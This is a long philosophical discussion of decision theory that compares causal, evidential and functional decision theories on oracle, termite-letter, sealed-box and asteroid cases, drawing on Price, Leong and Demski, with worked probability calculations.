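If a CDT agent has credence *c* that she will buy the armour, she values buying it at 9 + *c* and going without it at 11 − 9*c*. She should therefore buy it if *c* is above one fifth and go without it if *c* is below that. This means CDT recommends whichever choice she is confident she will make. An EDT agent who fully trusts the oracle goes without armour in either case, since she is certain to survive and would rather keep her savings.

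Gallow thinks it is a defect in CDT that its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. The same thing happens without foreknowledge in Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*, where an agent must go to Damascus or Aleppo and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted she would choose. The more confident a CDT agent is of going to one city, the more she prefers the other. This requires only a good predictor, so Gallow concludes that the pauper's problem is a new version of an old one.

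He also thinks that an agent should sometimes stop trusting the oracle while she deliberates. Suppose she can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. She should take the $100 anyway. As she reaches for it, she should grow more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered its prediction.

A case from Reuben Stern is more controversial. In it, smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells a woman deciding whether to smoke that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow adds the assumption that she is confident nothing else would blacken her lungs, and argues that she should refrain, because refraining would give her good evidence that the report was false or misleading.

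### Evidence about what causes what

Gallow first describes the causal facts, then asks what the agent should do. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, instead argues that an agent's evidence can bear on what counts as a cause.

In Price's main example, God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. Given the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. Satan, whom she trusts about the future, then tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. If she relies on this, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails is worth $49.50. Price notes that the coin could still be fair, since the world is full of unlikely coincidences and this one is odd only because she knows about it in advance.

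Lewis held that trustworthy news from the future should override what an agent knows about chances, which suggests that she should bet on tails. Price argues that betting on tails conflicts with Lewis's version of CDT if she is also free not to bet. Satan has told her how the coin will land if she bets, but Lewis required a CDT agent to use probabilities that are not conditional on her act. Price takes the unconditional probability of heads to be one half, so under Lewis's version of CDT she should bet on heads. She has no reason to decline a free bet, yet adding that option would then change her choice from tails to heads. Lewis knew of such cases and excluded them from his theory.

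This argument works only if the agent has no opinion about whether she will bet. If she gives probability *b* to betting, her unconditional probability of heads is

0.01*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*).

If she treats the outcome of the toss as fixed, as Gallow does, betting on tails is better when this is below one third, which happens once *b* exceeds about 0.34. A CDT agent who expects to accept the free bet will therefore choose tails. Price can reply that she has no such probability, because he agrees with Levi that an agent cannot predict her own act while she is deciding.

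Price's own solution follows a proposal by Ned Hall about chance. On Hall's view, trustworthy news from the future shows that the chances were not what they seemed, rather than overriding them. Price suggests treating causation similarly. He thinks "cause" is partly defined by the way beliefs about causes guide what a deliberating agent should expect given each of her acts. If she should expect the million given that she takes one box, and not otherwise, then taking one box counts as causing the predictor to have filled it. A CDT agent would then one-box as well.

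Price applies this to the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. In more realistic cases, he thinks evidential theorists should follow CDT's advice. He also allows for people who prefer an ordinary notion of cause, on which what an agent should do doesn't always follow from what her act causes. He recommends one-boxing in the supernatural versions on either notion of cause.

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop the point into a dilemma for causal theorists. They observe that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have placed the million in the box, CDT and EDT both recommend declining it. A causal theorist therefore has to consider whether the causal facts in Newcomb's problem are what they first seem.

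According to Gallow, Price agrees with Roberts that the agent, by putting the sticker on her own gift, causes Santa to have given her the toy. The termite letter makes this hard to accept. Once the letter arrives, the homeowner should be certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. If that certainty were enough for causation, paying would prevent an infestation that would have begun before the letter came, even though payers get termites as often as refusers. To reply that the letter is one of the cases in which evidential theorists should follow CDT, Price would need a reason to treat it differently from the sticker. The homeowner's trust in the letter can't be that reason, because she trusts the oracle just as much.

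### Which side of the match would have varied

The same letter could have been true for a different reason. Suppose the predictor releases termites into the house of everyone it expects to refuse, and still writes only when exactly one of the two conditions holds. Everyone with a policy of refusing now has termites and receives the letter, while a policy of paying still costs $10,990 on average. An FDT agent who knows this pays, because whether she has termites now depends on a forecast of her choice, as the contents of box B do in Newcomb's problem.

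The table compares these two predictors with an oracle who has seen the house and the future payment and reports the match. The second column uses FDT's account of what depends on the agent's choice.

| Why the statement is true | What would have been different if she had been going to do the opposite | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor writes only when it is true | Whether the letter came | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
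| The predictor infests the houses of expected refusers | Whether she had termites | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| The oracle has seen the house and the payment | What the oracle reported | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

In each case the homeowner has equally good reason to believe that her payment will match the state of her house. An EDT or CDT agent needs to know only this and that the presence or absence of termites is already settled. An FDT agent also needs to know why the payment and the state of the house will match.

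An honest informant may not know what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Gallow's oracle perceives the future much as other people perceive the present, but she doesn't perceive these alternatives, so a perfect record of prophecies gives no support to her opinions about them. A predictor is better placed, because it knows its own rule for sending letters and whether it has interfered with the house.

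The version of the letter in *termite dilemma* doesn't explain when the predictor sends it. It says that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay, or the building already has termites. It adds in brackets that the predictor didn't put the termites there. An FDT agent needs that remark to justify refusing. Without it, she should pay if, before the letter came, she thought there was more than a one in a thousand chance that the predictor infests the houses of people it expects to refuse.

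## A sealed box said to match the agent's output

An agent is about to answer "true" or "false". A sealed box on the table in front of her will also give one of these answers. She knows that the box takes no input and is stuck on either "true" or "false". A predictor she trusts tells her that the box's answer will be the same as hers.

Chris Leong put this case to Abram Demski in an online discussion that began in April 2019. Leong had asked whether an account of logical counterfactuals, that is, of what would happen if a decision function returned something else, would also settle how an agent should reason when she might be any of several observers. Demski found the connection appealing, and was considering a view on which anything that depends logically on an agent is an instance of her, whether it simulates her physically or only reasons about what she would do. Leong called this naive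 functionalism and offered the sealed box as a counterexample. Once the predictor has spoken, the agent has to treat the box's answer as linked to hers, but it is hard to believe that a device stuck on "true" is an instance of anybody. The predictor could also link the box to a second person in an unrelated situation, and on this view the box would then have two people's experiences at once.

The argument relies on Leong's view that a sentence from a predictor is enough to make the box subjunctively dependent on the agent, because dependence has more to do with what the agent knows than with what the box is like. This premise matters even to someone with no interest in whether boxes have experiences.

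### The Cooperation Game

Leong had argued for this premise in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018). Two players each choose A or B. They get 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. An honest informant tells Player 2 one of two things:

- She will inevitably make the same decision as Player 1.
- Player 1 will definitely choose A.

If Player 2 hears that the decisions will match, she compares both choosing A with both choosing B, and chooses A. If she hears that Player 1 will choose A, she compares matching him with failing to match him, and again chooses A. Both statements are therefore true whichever one she hears. Leong points out that the two cases are otherwise physically identical. In the first, she treats Player 1's choice as varying with hers, but in the second she treats it as fixed. If she hears both statements, only A is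 consistent with them, so she has nothing left to decide.

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, adds that the informant could tell one player that the choices will match and tell the other what his partner will choose. Only the first player would then regard the two choices as linked. If Leong is right, dependence can't simply be the relation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because two systems that compute the same function do so no matter what anyone tells them.

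One reader of *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* objected that a guarantee about the other player changes the game. In formal game theory, a game is a tree of possible moves, and the guarantee removes some branches. Player 2 then faces a different game depending on what she hears, although in ordinary language we would call it the same game. Leong can accept this, since the two trees still differ only because of what Player 2 knows.

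Leong's choice of payoffs causes more trouble. Suppose the players face the textbook prisoner's dilemma instead, and Player 1 is going to cooperate. If Player 2 hears that the choices will match, she cooperates, because she gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If she hears that Player 1 will cooperate, she defects to get 5 instead of 3, and the choices no longer match. The statement that the choices will match is therefore true only if she hears it. So when her choice depends on whether she treats the other player as fixed, an informant who wants to be reliably honest must first work out how she would respond, which requires some model of her. Leong's later version of the game includes a predictor who knows what both players will do on hearing either statement.

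The game also does not specify why Player 1 chooses A. If he would have chosen A whatever Player 2 did, then the informant's statement would have been false had she perversely chosen B. She has good reason to expect their choices to match, but the informant has given her no reason to think that Player 1 would have chosen B if she had.

### Consistent alternatives

Leong would reply that there is no further fact about what Player 1 would have done. If an agent and her surroundings are described completely, she can do only one thing. Alternatives exist only in models that leave something out, so he thinks we should ask which alternatives are consistent with what she knows. He calls a complete and consistent alternative of this kind a raw counterfactual.

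CDT's alternatives are not consistent in this way. To imagine a defector cooperating, a CDT agent imagines someone who is a defector until the moment of choice and then "magically" cooperates. FDT does better because it also changes every process linked to the agent, but it still requires supposing that her function *f* returns something it does not. Leong proposes replacing *f*, both in the agent and in everything linked to her, with a similar function *f*′ that actually returns the other answer.

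Yudkowsky and Soares rejected imagining a substitute function because the predictor would still forecast the real one. Leong avoids this problem by putting the substitute into the predictor too, but he needs to know beforehand which processes to change. Whether the sealed box is one of them is in dispute.

When several raw counterfactuals fit the agent's knowledge, Leong has her pick the best. Two fit in the sealed box case, one where she and the box both output "true" and one where they both output "false". If outputting "true" costs her $1 and she receives $100 when the box outputs "true", she should pay the dollar.

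Applied to the termite letter, the same rule has the uncomfortable result that the homeowner should pay. She knows the letter is true, so she can either pay and have no termites or refuse and have them, and paying is better. An EDT agent pays in this case, while an FDT agent refuses. If dependence is only variation across the alternatives that fit her knowledge, it is hard to tell apart from correlation.

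Leong's method of having the agent forget something might help. He introduced it after the Cooperation Game for problems in which only one alternative fits what the agent knows. An agent who sees a million dollars in a glass box, and knows that the predictor is perfect, can already infer that she will leave the thousand. To give her a real choice, Leong erases her knowledge of the box's contents and of what she will decide, and compares everyone who might reach the end of the problem. Those who leave the thousand finish with $1,000,000, and those who take it finish with $1,000. On this revised view, dependence is sometimes relative to a state of knowledge that the agent only imagines having.

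If the homeowner forgot that the letter had come, she would see that a policy of refusing costs less and would refuse. But Leong holds that problems with several consistent alternatives don't need erasure, and the homeowner's problem has two such alternatives.

The result also depends on what the agent forgets. Suppose she opens the sealed box, finds it stuck on "true", and still trusts the predictor's statement. Then "true" is the only answer consistent with what she believes. If she forgets what she saw, her answer and the box's vary together again. If she instead forgets the predictor's statement, the box stays fixed and she can answer either way. Leong suggests that logical counterfactuals are in general about knowing which information to erase, but his treatment is informal and gives no general rule for choosing it. Without such a rule, the agent can't use erasure to find out whether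 the box depends on her.

### A logical cause for every logical correlation

Demski was inclined to agree that dependence is relative to what an agent knows, as he also suggested in his reply to MacAskill, but he did not see how this counted against his view. He also denied that the box had to be an instance of the agent. He wanted to defend only the weaker claim that anything subjunctively linked to the agent has her somewhere in its computation, including its past.

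His example is a transcript of a conversation. The transcript isn't conscious, but its words are there because somebody spoke them, and nobody could work out from the beginning how the page came to be without working out what the speakers said. The same is true of anything an agent causes. Demski suggests this also holds for logical correlations, so a box that very reliably gives the agent's answer "must be related to me somehow".

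He later stated the claim more carefully, as one about agents who understand their situation. He knew of no case in which an agent correctly pictures the world and concludes from that picture that something is logically correlated with her act, but the correlation has no logical cause. By a logical cause he means something like a copy of the agent in the computation of the correlated thing. Statisticians similarly expect a lasting correlation to have a causal explanation, even if neither variable causes the other.

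The claim fits many of the predictors that an FDT agent one-boxes against, including the simulator and the Omega that counts her past choices. It also explains why she two-boxes against a predictor who looks only at her nationality, at least if the people whose choices make up that predictor's statistics don't share her reasoning.

It is much less clear what counts as a logical cause or as an instance of an agent, and Demski said most of his uncertainty was about these concepts. He added that if something seemed to depend on an agent without containing an instance of her, he could either count more things as instances or deny that it depended on her. This makes the claim hard to refute, because without an independent test of dependence, a defender can say that any box with no trace of the agent in its history doesn't really depend on her. A later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*,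 calls the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" apart from some mathematics, though with lowered confidence because its author had not worked out a detailed theory.

Leong accused Demski of moving between a modest claim, that the agent appears somewhere in a thing's history, and a bold one, that the thing contains a consciousness. Demski answered that the two might turn out to be the same, on grounds of simplicity. An agent who only wants to know whether the box depends on her can ignore the bold claim. Leong thought that even the modest claim failed here, because the agent is in the predictor's past but not in the past of either kind of box.

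### How the agent came to believe it

Demski replied by asking how Leong would reliably put an agent into the state he describes. If the agent trusts the predictor for no reason, she may simply have started with bad beliefs. One can make any decision theory look foolish by giving an agent beliefs that nobody should have and then criticizing how she acts on them. Demski rejects the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT on similar grounds.

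He illustrates the question with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega pays her a large sum, say $10,000, if she would have paid the $10 on heads. Agents who would pay gain an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $10 = $4,995. The only way to reliably put agents in the losing position is to give them a real chance of being in the winning one, and that chance makes paying attractive. If tails had a probability of one in a million, agents who would pay would lose nearly $10 on average.

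Leong asked why anyone needs a reliable way to put an agent into the state. Isn't it enough that the agent might end up there?

The sealed-box example would refute the claim that every correlation an agent believes in has a logical cause, but Demski's claim is only about agents with a good picture of the world. He imagines a box that happens to contain a slip of paper listing the agent's exact actions, a predictor who happens to guess this, and an agent who happens to trust the predictor. All the agent's predictions come true, but Demski says something has still gone wrong, because she is mistaken about what would have happened if she had acted otherwise.

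If dependence is relative to knowledge, it is a little awkward to call her mistaken, because relative to what she knows, the box does vary with her answer. Demski's wording suggests judging her from the standpoint of people who know more than she does. They know about the slip of paper, so they wouldn't expect it to read differently if she changed her mind.

The agent herself can't tell a lucky guess from a careful simulation by listening to the predictor. But she can ask how confident she should be in the match if luck is a serious possibility. Suppose she gives probability *m* to something tying the box's answer to hers, which would guarantee a match, and otherwise thinks that a match is as likely as not. Her probability of a match is then

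*m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2.

To be 99% sure of the match, she must be 98% sure that there is such a tie. So an agent with good reason to be confident in the predictor's statement already has good reason to think that something explains the match. The calculation doesn't show that the explanation involves a copy of her.

Leong did suggest one way she could come to trust the predictor. She might examine its source code after it has run, with the program built into hardware so that she knows nobody has altered it. This would give her excellent grounds for trust and also show her how the predictor produces the match.

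### A predictor that is only fairly good

Demski expected Leong to fall back on a weaker correlation, with a predictor that is right only somewhat more often than chance and so might seem too crude to contain anything like a copy of the agent. Demski answered this case with a dilemma about what the agent can foresee.

If the agent already knows what the predictor will forecast, that knowledge screens off the forecast from her act, and from her point of view no correlation is left to explain. If she can't confidently foresee the forecast, the predictor has information about her act that she lacks. Even a poor predictor must then have a significant tie to her. For example, it may have watched her make similar decisions, in which case the correlation comes from earlier instances of her.

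An unforeseen forecast doesn't imply that the predictor has hidden information. Suppose that 80% of people answer "true", and that the predictor picks a "true" box 80% of the time, at random. The box matches the person's answer in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Nobody can foresee which box the predictor will pick, yet it has no information about any individual. This doesn't undermine Demski's conclusion, because there is no correlation here either. The box is as likely to say "true" for someone who answers "false" as for anyone else.

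A predictor that reads genes is a more serious difficulty. Suppose half of all people have a gene that makes 60% of them answer "true", while only 40% of people without it do. The predictor uses a blood test to check each person for the gene, picks a "true" box for those who have it and a "false" box for those who don't, and is right 60% of the time. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene can't predict which box it will pick. When she learns that she is going to answer "true", her probability that the box will say "true" rises from 50% to 60%. The predictor has information that she lacks, but this information comes from the blood test, not from any earlier decision of hers.

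Demski could say that this is an ordinary common cause, like the smoking lesion, and so not a logical correlation. That seems right, and an FDT agent would treat the box as fixed. But then the dilemma establishes less than he wanted, because it shows only that a predictor with real information about the agent has some connection to her, not that the connection includes her reasoning. An agent who hears only that the box matches people's answers 60% of the time doesn't know whether the connection includes her reasoning.

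### Simulating the agent and picking a box

Demski then described a predictor for which the sealed box makes good sense. It simulates the agent and deliberately chooses a box with the same output.

Imagine a storeroom of numbered boxes, some stuck on "true" and others on "false" since they were made. The predictor takes out a box and simulates how the agent would answer with that box in front of her. It puts the box on the table if the answers match and tries another if they don't. Suppose the agent would answer "true" whatever number she sees, and the predictor chooses box 17. She can read the number but doesn't know which answer the box will give, although both she and the box will answer "true".

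| | Her function returns "true", as it does | If it had returned "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the table | Box 17 | Some other box |
| Answer of the box on the table | "True" | "False" |
| Answer of box 17 | "True" | "True" |

If the agent had answered differently, the predictor would have picked a different box, so the answer of "the box that was picked" varies with hers. Box 17's answer would still have been "true", but that box would have been back in the storeroom. Kocurek draws a similar distinction between the number of planets and the number eight.

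Confusing the two can cost an agent money. Suppose again that answering "true" costs her $1, and that someone has promised her $100 if the box on the table says "true", whichever box that turns out to be. An FDT agent answers "true" and gains $99, since her function determines which kind of box the predictor brings out. Now suppose the promise, made before the predictor chose, was about box 17 in particular, wherever it might end up. An FDT agent then answers "false" and keeps her dollar, because if box 17 says "true", the predictor would have left it on the shelf and she would still collect the $100. A CDT agent answers "false" in both cases. An EDT agent answers "true" in both, because she can see that the box on the table is box 17 and she expects its answer to match hers.

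This is a good answer to Leong's claim that a correlation can exist with no trace of the agent behind it. The process that chose the box contained a copy of her, which is why she can rely on the match. But the answer concedes Leong's original point about the box itself, because the agent is in the predictor's past but not in box 17's. The predictor's statement makes box 17's answer evidentially linked to hers, but doesn't make it depend on her.

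Demski later granted that the example leaves a difficulty. If the agent had answered differently, the predictor would have chosen a different box. But once she knows which box it chose, it is natural to read the evidence as meaning that this same box would have had different contents. If she doesn't know that the predictor chose from a storeroom, she can't correct this from the statement alone. The statement would also have been true if the predictor had simulated her, opened box 17 and set it to her answer, in which case the contents of box 17 would have depended on her.

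Leong's example of two people linked to one box shows how much can depend on the predictor's method. Suppose the predictor tells both Alice and Bob that box 17 will match them. It can honestly say this only if they will give the same answer. If Alice had been going to answer "false" while Bob still answered "true", no box in the storeroom would have matched them both, and the predictor would have had to keep quiet to at least one of them, as the termite predictor does when its letter would be false. Alice and Bob can each trust the statement because the predictor simulated them, and the box need not contain either simulation.

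Leong accepted the point about the simulating predictor. He also recognized that an agent who reads the predictor's source code will find the part that chooses between the boxes, and will know that a different answer would have gotten her a different box. He proposed having a checker read the code for her so that she would not see that part.

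## A checker vouches for the predictor: the asteroid case

Leong's checker, which he called the Truth Tester, reads the predictor's source code and verifies that the predictor is accurate. The agent reads only the Truth Tester's code and confirms that it works. Leong wrote that, from her subjective point of view, the case in which the box's answer differs from hers "doesn't happen".

Demski replaced the box with an asteroid, which no predictor could keep in a storeroom. The predictor tells the agent that the direction she is about to turn her head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a particular asteroid. She does not know the orbit. Once she believes the predictor, learning which way she turns would give her information about the orbit, and vice versa.

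Demski admitted some difficulty with this case. On his view, something like a copy of the agent ought to explain the match, but it is hard to see how an asteroid could have one in its history.

### Demski's answer

Demski first replied that the checker changes little. The agent can't read the predictor's code, but she can guess what it does. Perhaps the predictor forecast her movement and then picked an asteroid that fitted, or picked the asteroid first and then chose an equation relating its orbit to her movement. She has good reason to suspect something like this, because the asteroid is so unlikely to mirror her thinking in any deeper way. The checker leaves her less certain of the method, but Demski thought his explanation of the sealed box could still hold under some uncertainty.

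Finding a match would be easy. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids. Under a rule such as "left if the orbital period, rounded to whole days, is odd, and right if it is even", roughly half of all asteroids will fit whichever way the agent turns. A predictor that expects her to turn left only has to name one with an odd period.

Demski then noticed a problem. If the predictor had expected a different movement, it would have named a different asteroid or equation. But the agent already knows which asteroid and equation it named, so she should expect that same asteroid to have one orbit if she turns left and another if she turns right. What she expects given each act therefore seems to differ from what would have happened if she had acted otherwise.

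This would not surprise Fernandes, who argues in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that we should distinguish the counterfactuals we use when we want to control something from those we use to reason about evidence. In her view, standard accounts in the tradition of David Lewis run into trouble because they use a single relation for both purposes.

Demski had reasons to resist such a split. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he recalls arguing, at times strongly, for a view of counterfactuals he calls "CDT=EDT", mainly because he knew of no other coherent framework for logical counterfactuals. He has since added that he no longer endorses the direction of that post. His first answer to Leong, in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, mentions an earlier hope that ordinary conditional probabilities might serve as logical counterfactuals. This would require the agent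 to reason as if she had not yet learned certain logical facts, and nobody had found a good way to do that.

He soon withdrew the suggestion that the two expectations differ. The agent doesn't yet know what she will do, so she has no reason to tie any particular asteroid to any particular movement. She can't say, for example, which asteroid would have gone with a right turn. She only suspects that some mapping from her movements to asteroids exists, "whatever that means".

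Demski added that the difficulty existed before Leong introduced the checker, since the agent with the sealed box also knows which box the predictor chose. He ended by asking, about his own view, in what sense an event must "vary with" an agent before we can conclude that a copy of her is somewhere in its causal or logical ancestry. He did not answer this question in that exchange.

### Two statements about one asteroid

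The following version of the case, with the calculations based on it, is original to this report. It gives the predictor one asteroid and two equations. A small asteroid may hit a warehouse that the agent owns, and she is about to turn her head left or right. The predictor, which knows the orbit and can forecast her turn, may make one of two statements:

- S: you will turn left if and only if the asteroid misses.
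- S′: you will turn left if and only if the asteroid hits.

Suppose that she will turn the same way whatever the predictor says. Each combination of turn and orbit then makes exactly one of the statements true:

| | Asteroid misses | Asteroid hits |
|---|---|---|
| She turns left | S | S′ |
| She turns right | S′ | S |

The predictor can therefore always say something true, and nothing has to connect her neck to the asteroid.

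Suppose that the asteroid has a 99% chance of missing, and that she thinks she is as likely to turn left as right. There is a 49.5% chance that she turns left and the asteroid misses, and a 0.5% chance that she turns right and it hits. S is true only in these two cases, so if S is true, the chance of a miss is 49.5 out of 50, which is still 99%. Hearing S should therefore not change how worried she is about the warehouse. It does tell her that she will probably turn left, because the probability of that rises from 50% to 99%.

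The result is different if she already had a good idea of what she would do:

| Her probability of turning left before she hears S | Chance of a miss after she hears S |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% |

A woman who always turns left can relax when she hears S, but one who always turns right should start moving her stock out of the warehouse. Both learn something about the asteroid, because each knows which way she turns and can work out the other half of the match.

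This version also shows what is wrong with Demski's reason for withdrawing his original view, which was that the agent couldn't say which asteroid went with which movement. Here, with even odds on turning left or right, she can say which statement goes with which turn. Before the predictor speaks, she gives S a probability of 99% if she turns left and 1% if she turns right. So if she had been going to turn right, the predictor would almost certainly have said S′, and the asteroid would have missed anyway. Yet once she has heard S, she is certain that the asteroid hits if she turns right. The two expectations differ, and Demski's original view was better than his later one, at least when the agent knows which equations the predictor could have used.

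### An agent who reacts to what she hears

So far she has ignored what the predictor says, but most people would not. Suppose she has a stiff neck and would pay $1,000 to avoid turning left, and a hit would cost her $1,000,000. If the predictor says nothing, she turns right. She could respond to the two statements in four ways. The last column gives her average loss if the asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting.

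| How she responds | True statements if it misses | True statements if it hits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, whatever she hears | S | S′ | $11,000 |
| Right, whatever she hears | S′ | S | $10,000 |
| The turn that implies a miss | S and S′ | Neither | $10,000 to $10,990 |
| The turn that implies a hit | S and S′ are both false | S and S′ | $10,000 to $10,010 |

The ranges depend on which statement the predictor prefers when both would be true.

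In the third row, the agent turns left if she hears S and right if she hears S′. If the asteroid is going to hit, her response makes whichever statement she hears false. The predictor can then be honest with her only by keeping quiet. So unless the checker knows how the agent will respond, it can't vouch for a predictor that must always speak.

If this agent understands herself, she knows as soon as she hears S, before she has moved her head, that the asteroid will miss, so she seems to have no reason to turn left and hurt her neck. But if she stops turning left when she hears S, the second row of the table applies, and she hears S only if the asteroid is going to hit.

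To know when to keep quiet, the predictor must work out how she would respond to a statement that would then be false. Leong encountered a similar problem with the glass box. A perfect predictor can never show a full box to someone who would take both boxes, but it still needs to know what that person would do if shown one. He suggests that the predictor simulate the person's response to an input representing the impossible situation.

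A predictor built this way tells simulated copies of the agent S even when S is false. The checker vouches only for what the predictor tells the real agent. An agent who suspects she is a copy therefore can't be sure of S, however much she trusts the checker. But this doubt gives her no reason to turn left. If she is a copy, turning left doesn't move the asteroid and may lead the predictor to say S to the original, who will then hurt her neck.

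### What the theories advise

The predictor has said S, and the agent fully trusts it. An EDT agent expects to lose $1,000 if she turns left and $1,000,000 if she turns right, so she turns left. If the predictor had said S′, she would have turned right, which is free and implies a miss. These two responses put her in the third row of the table.

A CDT agent turns right. Her turn has no effect on the orbit, so turning left costs her $1,000 more, however likely she thinks a hit is. If she is sure of her choice, she concludes from S that her warehouse will be destroyed. She would prefer to have heard S′, but she still sees nothing to gain from turning left.

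An FDT agent also turns right if she thinks the predictor merely chose between two statements, because then the statement she hears depends on her decision function, but the asteroid's orbit does not. With a 1% chance of a hit and a predictor that speaks only when S is true, her calculation is the same as for the termite letter. Hearing S doesn't change this, just as seeing the million makes no difference to her when the boxes are glass. Schwarz traces this to the hypotheses FDT compares, which concern what FDT recommends to every agent who follows it, not just the present choice.

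The FDT agent would turn left if the orbit itself depended on her. Suppose that engineers simulated her hearing S years ago and put a rocket on the asteroid. They used it to steer the asteroid into the warehouse if the simulation turned right and away from the warehouse if it turned left. S would then be true whichever way she turned. Let *m* be her credence, before the predictor speaks, in some arrangement like this. A policy of turning left on hearing S saves her $999,000 if the arrangement exists and costs her at most $990 on average if it doesn't. She should adopt the policy if

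*m* × $999,000 > (1 − *m*) × $990,

which holds once *m* is above about one in a thousand.

Leong's own rule favours a left turn. Two alternatives are consistent with what the agent knows: she turns left and the asteroid misses, or she turns right and it hits. Leong's rule is to pick the better one. But he also says that we get such alternatives by replacing or altering part of a causal model. The agent has no causal model of how the predictor arrived at S, because the Truth Tester's purpose is to keep it from her. If she had a model in which the predictor chooses between S and S′, altering her turn would change the statement but not whether the asteroid hits.

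In some versions of these theories, the agent searches for proofs about what follows from each act. One commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* says that counterfactuals "are about what the agent will prove, not what's true". An agent who accepts S as an axiom can prove that the asteroid misses if she turns left and hits if she turns right, so she turns left. To get FDT's answer, she must decide how to respond to S before adding it to her axioms.

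Demski drew the same contrast in his first answer to Leong. CDT and EDT are "local" theories, because the agent uses everything she has learned so far. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, is "global", because it compares ways of responding across all the states of information she might have been in. He thought counterfactuals are easier to handle in a global theory. The table of four responses supports this, because we could fill it in without deciding where the asteroid would have gone if she had turned the other way. The local question is hard because she has already heard S and must decide what to hold fixed.

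### How much trust survives the chain

The agent has not checked the predictor herself, but she can still reasonably believe it. People reasonably rely on experts all the time for claims they cannot verify. The usual rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt her probability as your own. If a good forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and you know nothing that she doesn't, you should too.

Each act of deference adds some doubt. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the Truth Tester judges predictors correctly, and also 99% sure that the predictor tells the truth if the Truth Tester approves it. The chance that at least one of these fails is at most 1% + 1% = 2%, so she can be at least 98% sure that both hold. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%. With a hundred such links, the guaranteed minimum would fall to zero.

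The checker's 98% guarantee may not be enough for an EDT agent, even though she needs barely more than even odds to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The rule for deferring to experts applies only if she knows nothing the expert doesn't, and when she considers turning right, she supposes something the checker has not taken into account. She needs the chance of a hit given that the prediction was S *and* she turns right, which can be far below 98%.

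Suppose that she is 98% sure of the chain, and that if it has failed, the predictor picked its statement by tossing a coin. The odds on her turn are even, and she turns the same way whatever she hears. With a 1% chance of a hit, there are two likely ways for her to hear S and turn right:

- The chain holds and the asteroid hits, with probability 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0049.
- The chain has failed and the asteroid misses, with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.00495.

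The chance of a hit given a right turn is 50%, once we count the tiny chance that the chain has failed and the asteroid hits anyway. Turning right would give her as much reason to doubt the checker as to fear for her warehouse.

The rarer the hit, the more a right turn counts against the checker:

| Chance of a hit before anyone speaks | Expected loss, left turn | Expected loss, right turn |
|---|---|---|
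| 1 in 100 | $1,102 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,001 | $9,804 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $99 |

If the chance of a hit is below about 1 in 100,000, an EDT agent who is 98% sure of the chain therefore turns right, as a CDT agent does. If the chance is one in a million, she would have to be about 99.8% sure of the chain to turn left. An asteroid hitting a particular warehouse is much less likely than one in a million.

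This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because a full box and an empty box are both ordinary outcomes. Whichever act the agent considers, she can suppose that the predictor was right without supposing anything very unlikely. The asteroid story has its effect because it links her turn to something that astronomy would normally settle, and her knowledge of astronomy counts against the link whenever the two conflict.

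### What the checker certified

The Truth Tester verified that the predictor is "accurate", which could mean either of two things:

- The statements the predictor makes are true.
- The statements the predictor makes would have been true whatever the agent did.

If only the first certificate holds, S is true, and the agent will either turn left and keep her warehouse or turn right and lose it. If the second holds too, then even if she turns left, the asteroid would have hit had she turned right. The second certificate is a claim about the asteroid, so a checker who reads the predictor's code can't support it unless something in the code, such as an instruction to fire a rocket, could change the asteroid's orbit.

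A defender of the second reading might appeal to what "accurate" ordinarily means. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees isn't accurate just because the room happens to be at 20 degrees. It must also be true that it would have shown 25 if the room had been that warm. But this supports a third certificate, that whatever the agent had been going to do, the predictor would have said something true or kept quiet. An accurate predictor would have said S′ to an agent who was going to turn right under a harmless asteroid. Its report would have changed to fit the facts, as an accurate thermometer's reading would. This doesn't mean that the way the agent turns their head controls the asteroid's orbit, any more than a thermometer's accuracy means that its reading controls the room's temperature.

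Reading another system's code can reveal what this kind of assurance leaves out. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) study a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between algorithms that can read each other's source code. They treat this as the limiting case of what real agents normally face, which is knowing something about each other from outside the game.

Now suppose that a player can't read the other program, and a checker tells her only that it will make the same move as she does. Suppose also that she would cooperate on hearing this. The checker's statement is then true whether the program copies her move or always cooperates. With the textbook payoffs, she should cooperate with the copier, because she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if the program always cooperates, an FDT agent who could read its code would defect and get 5 instead of 3.

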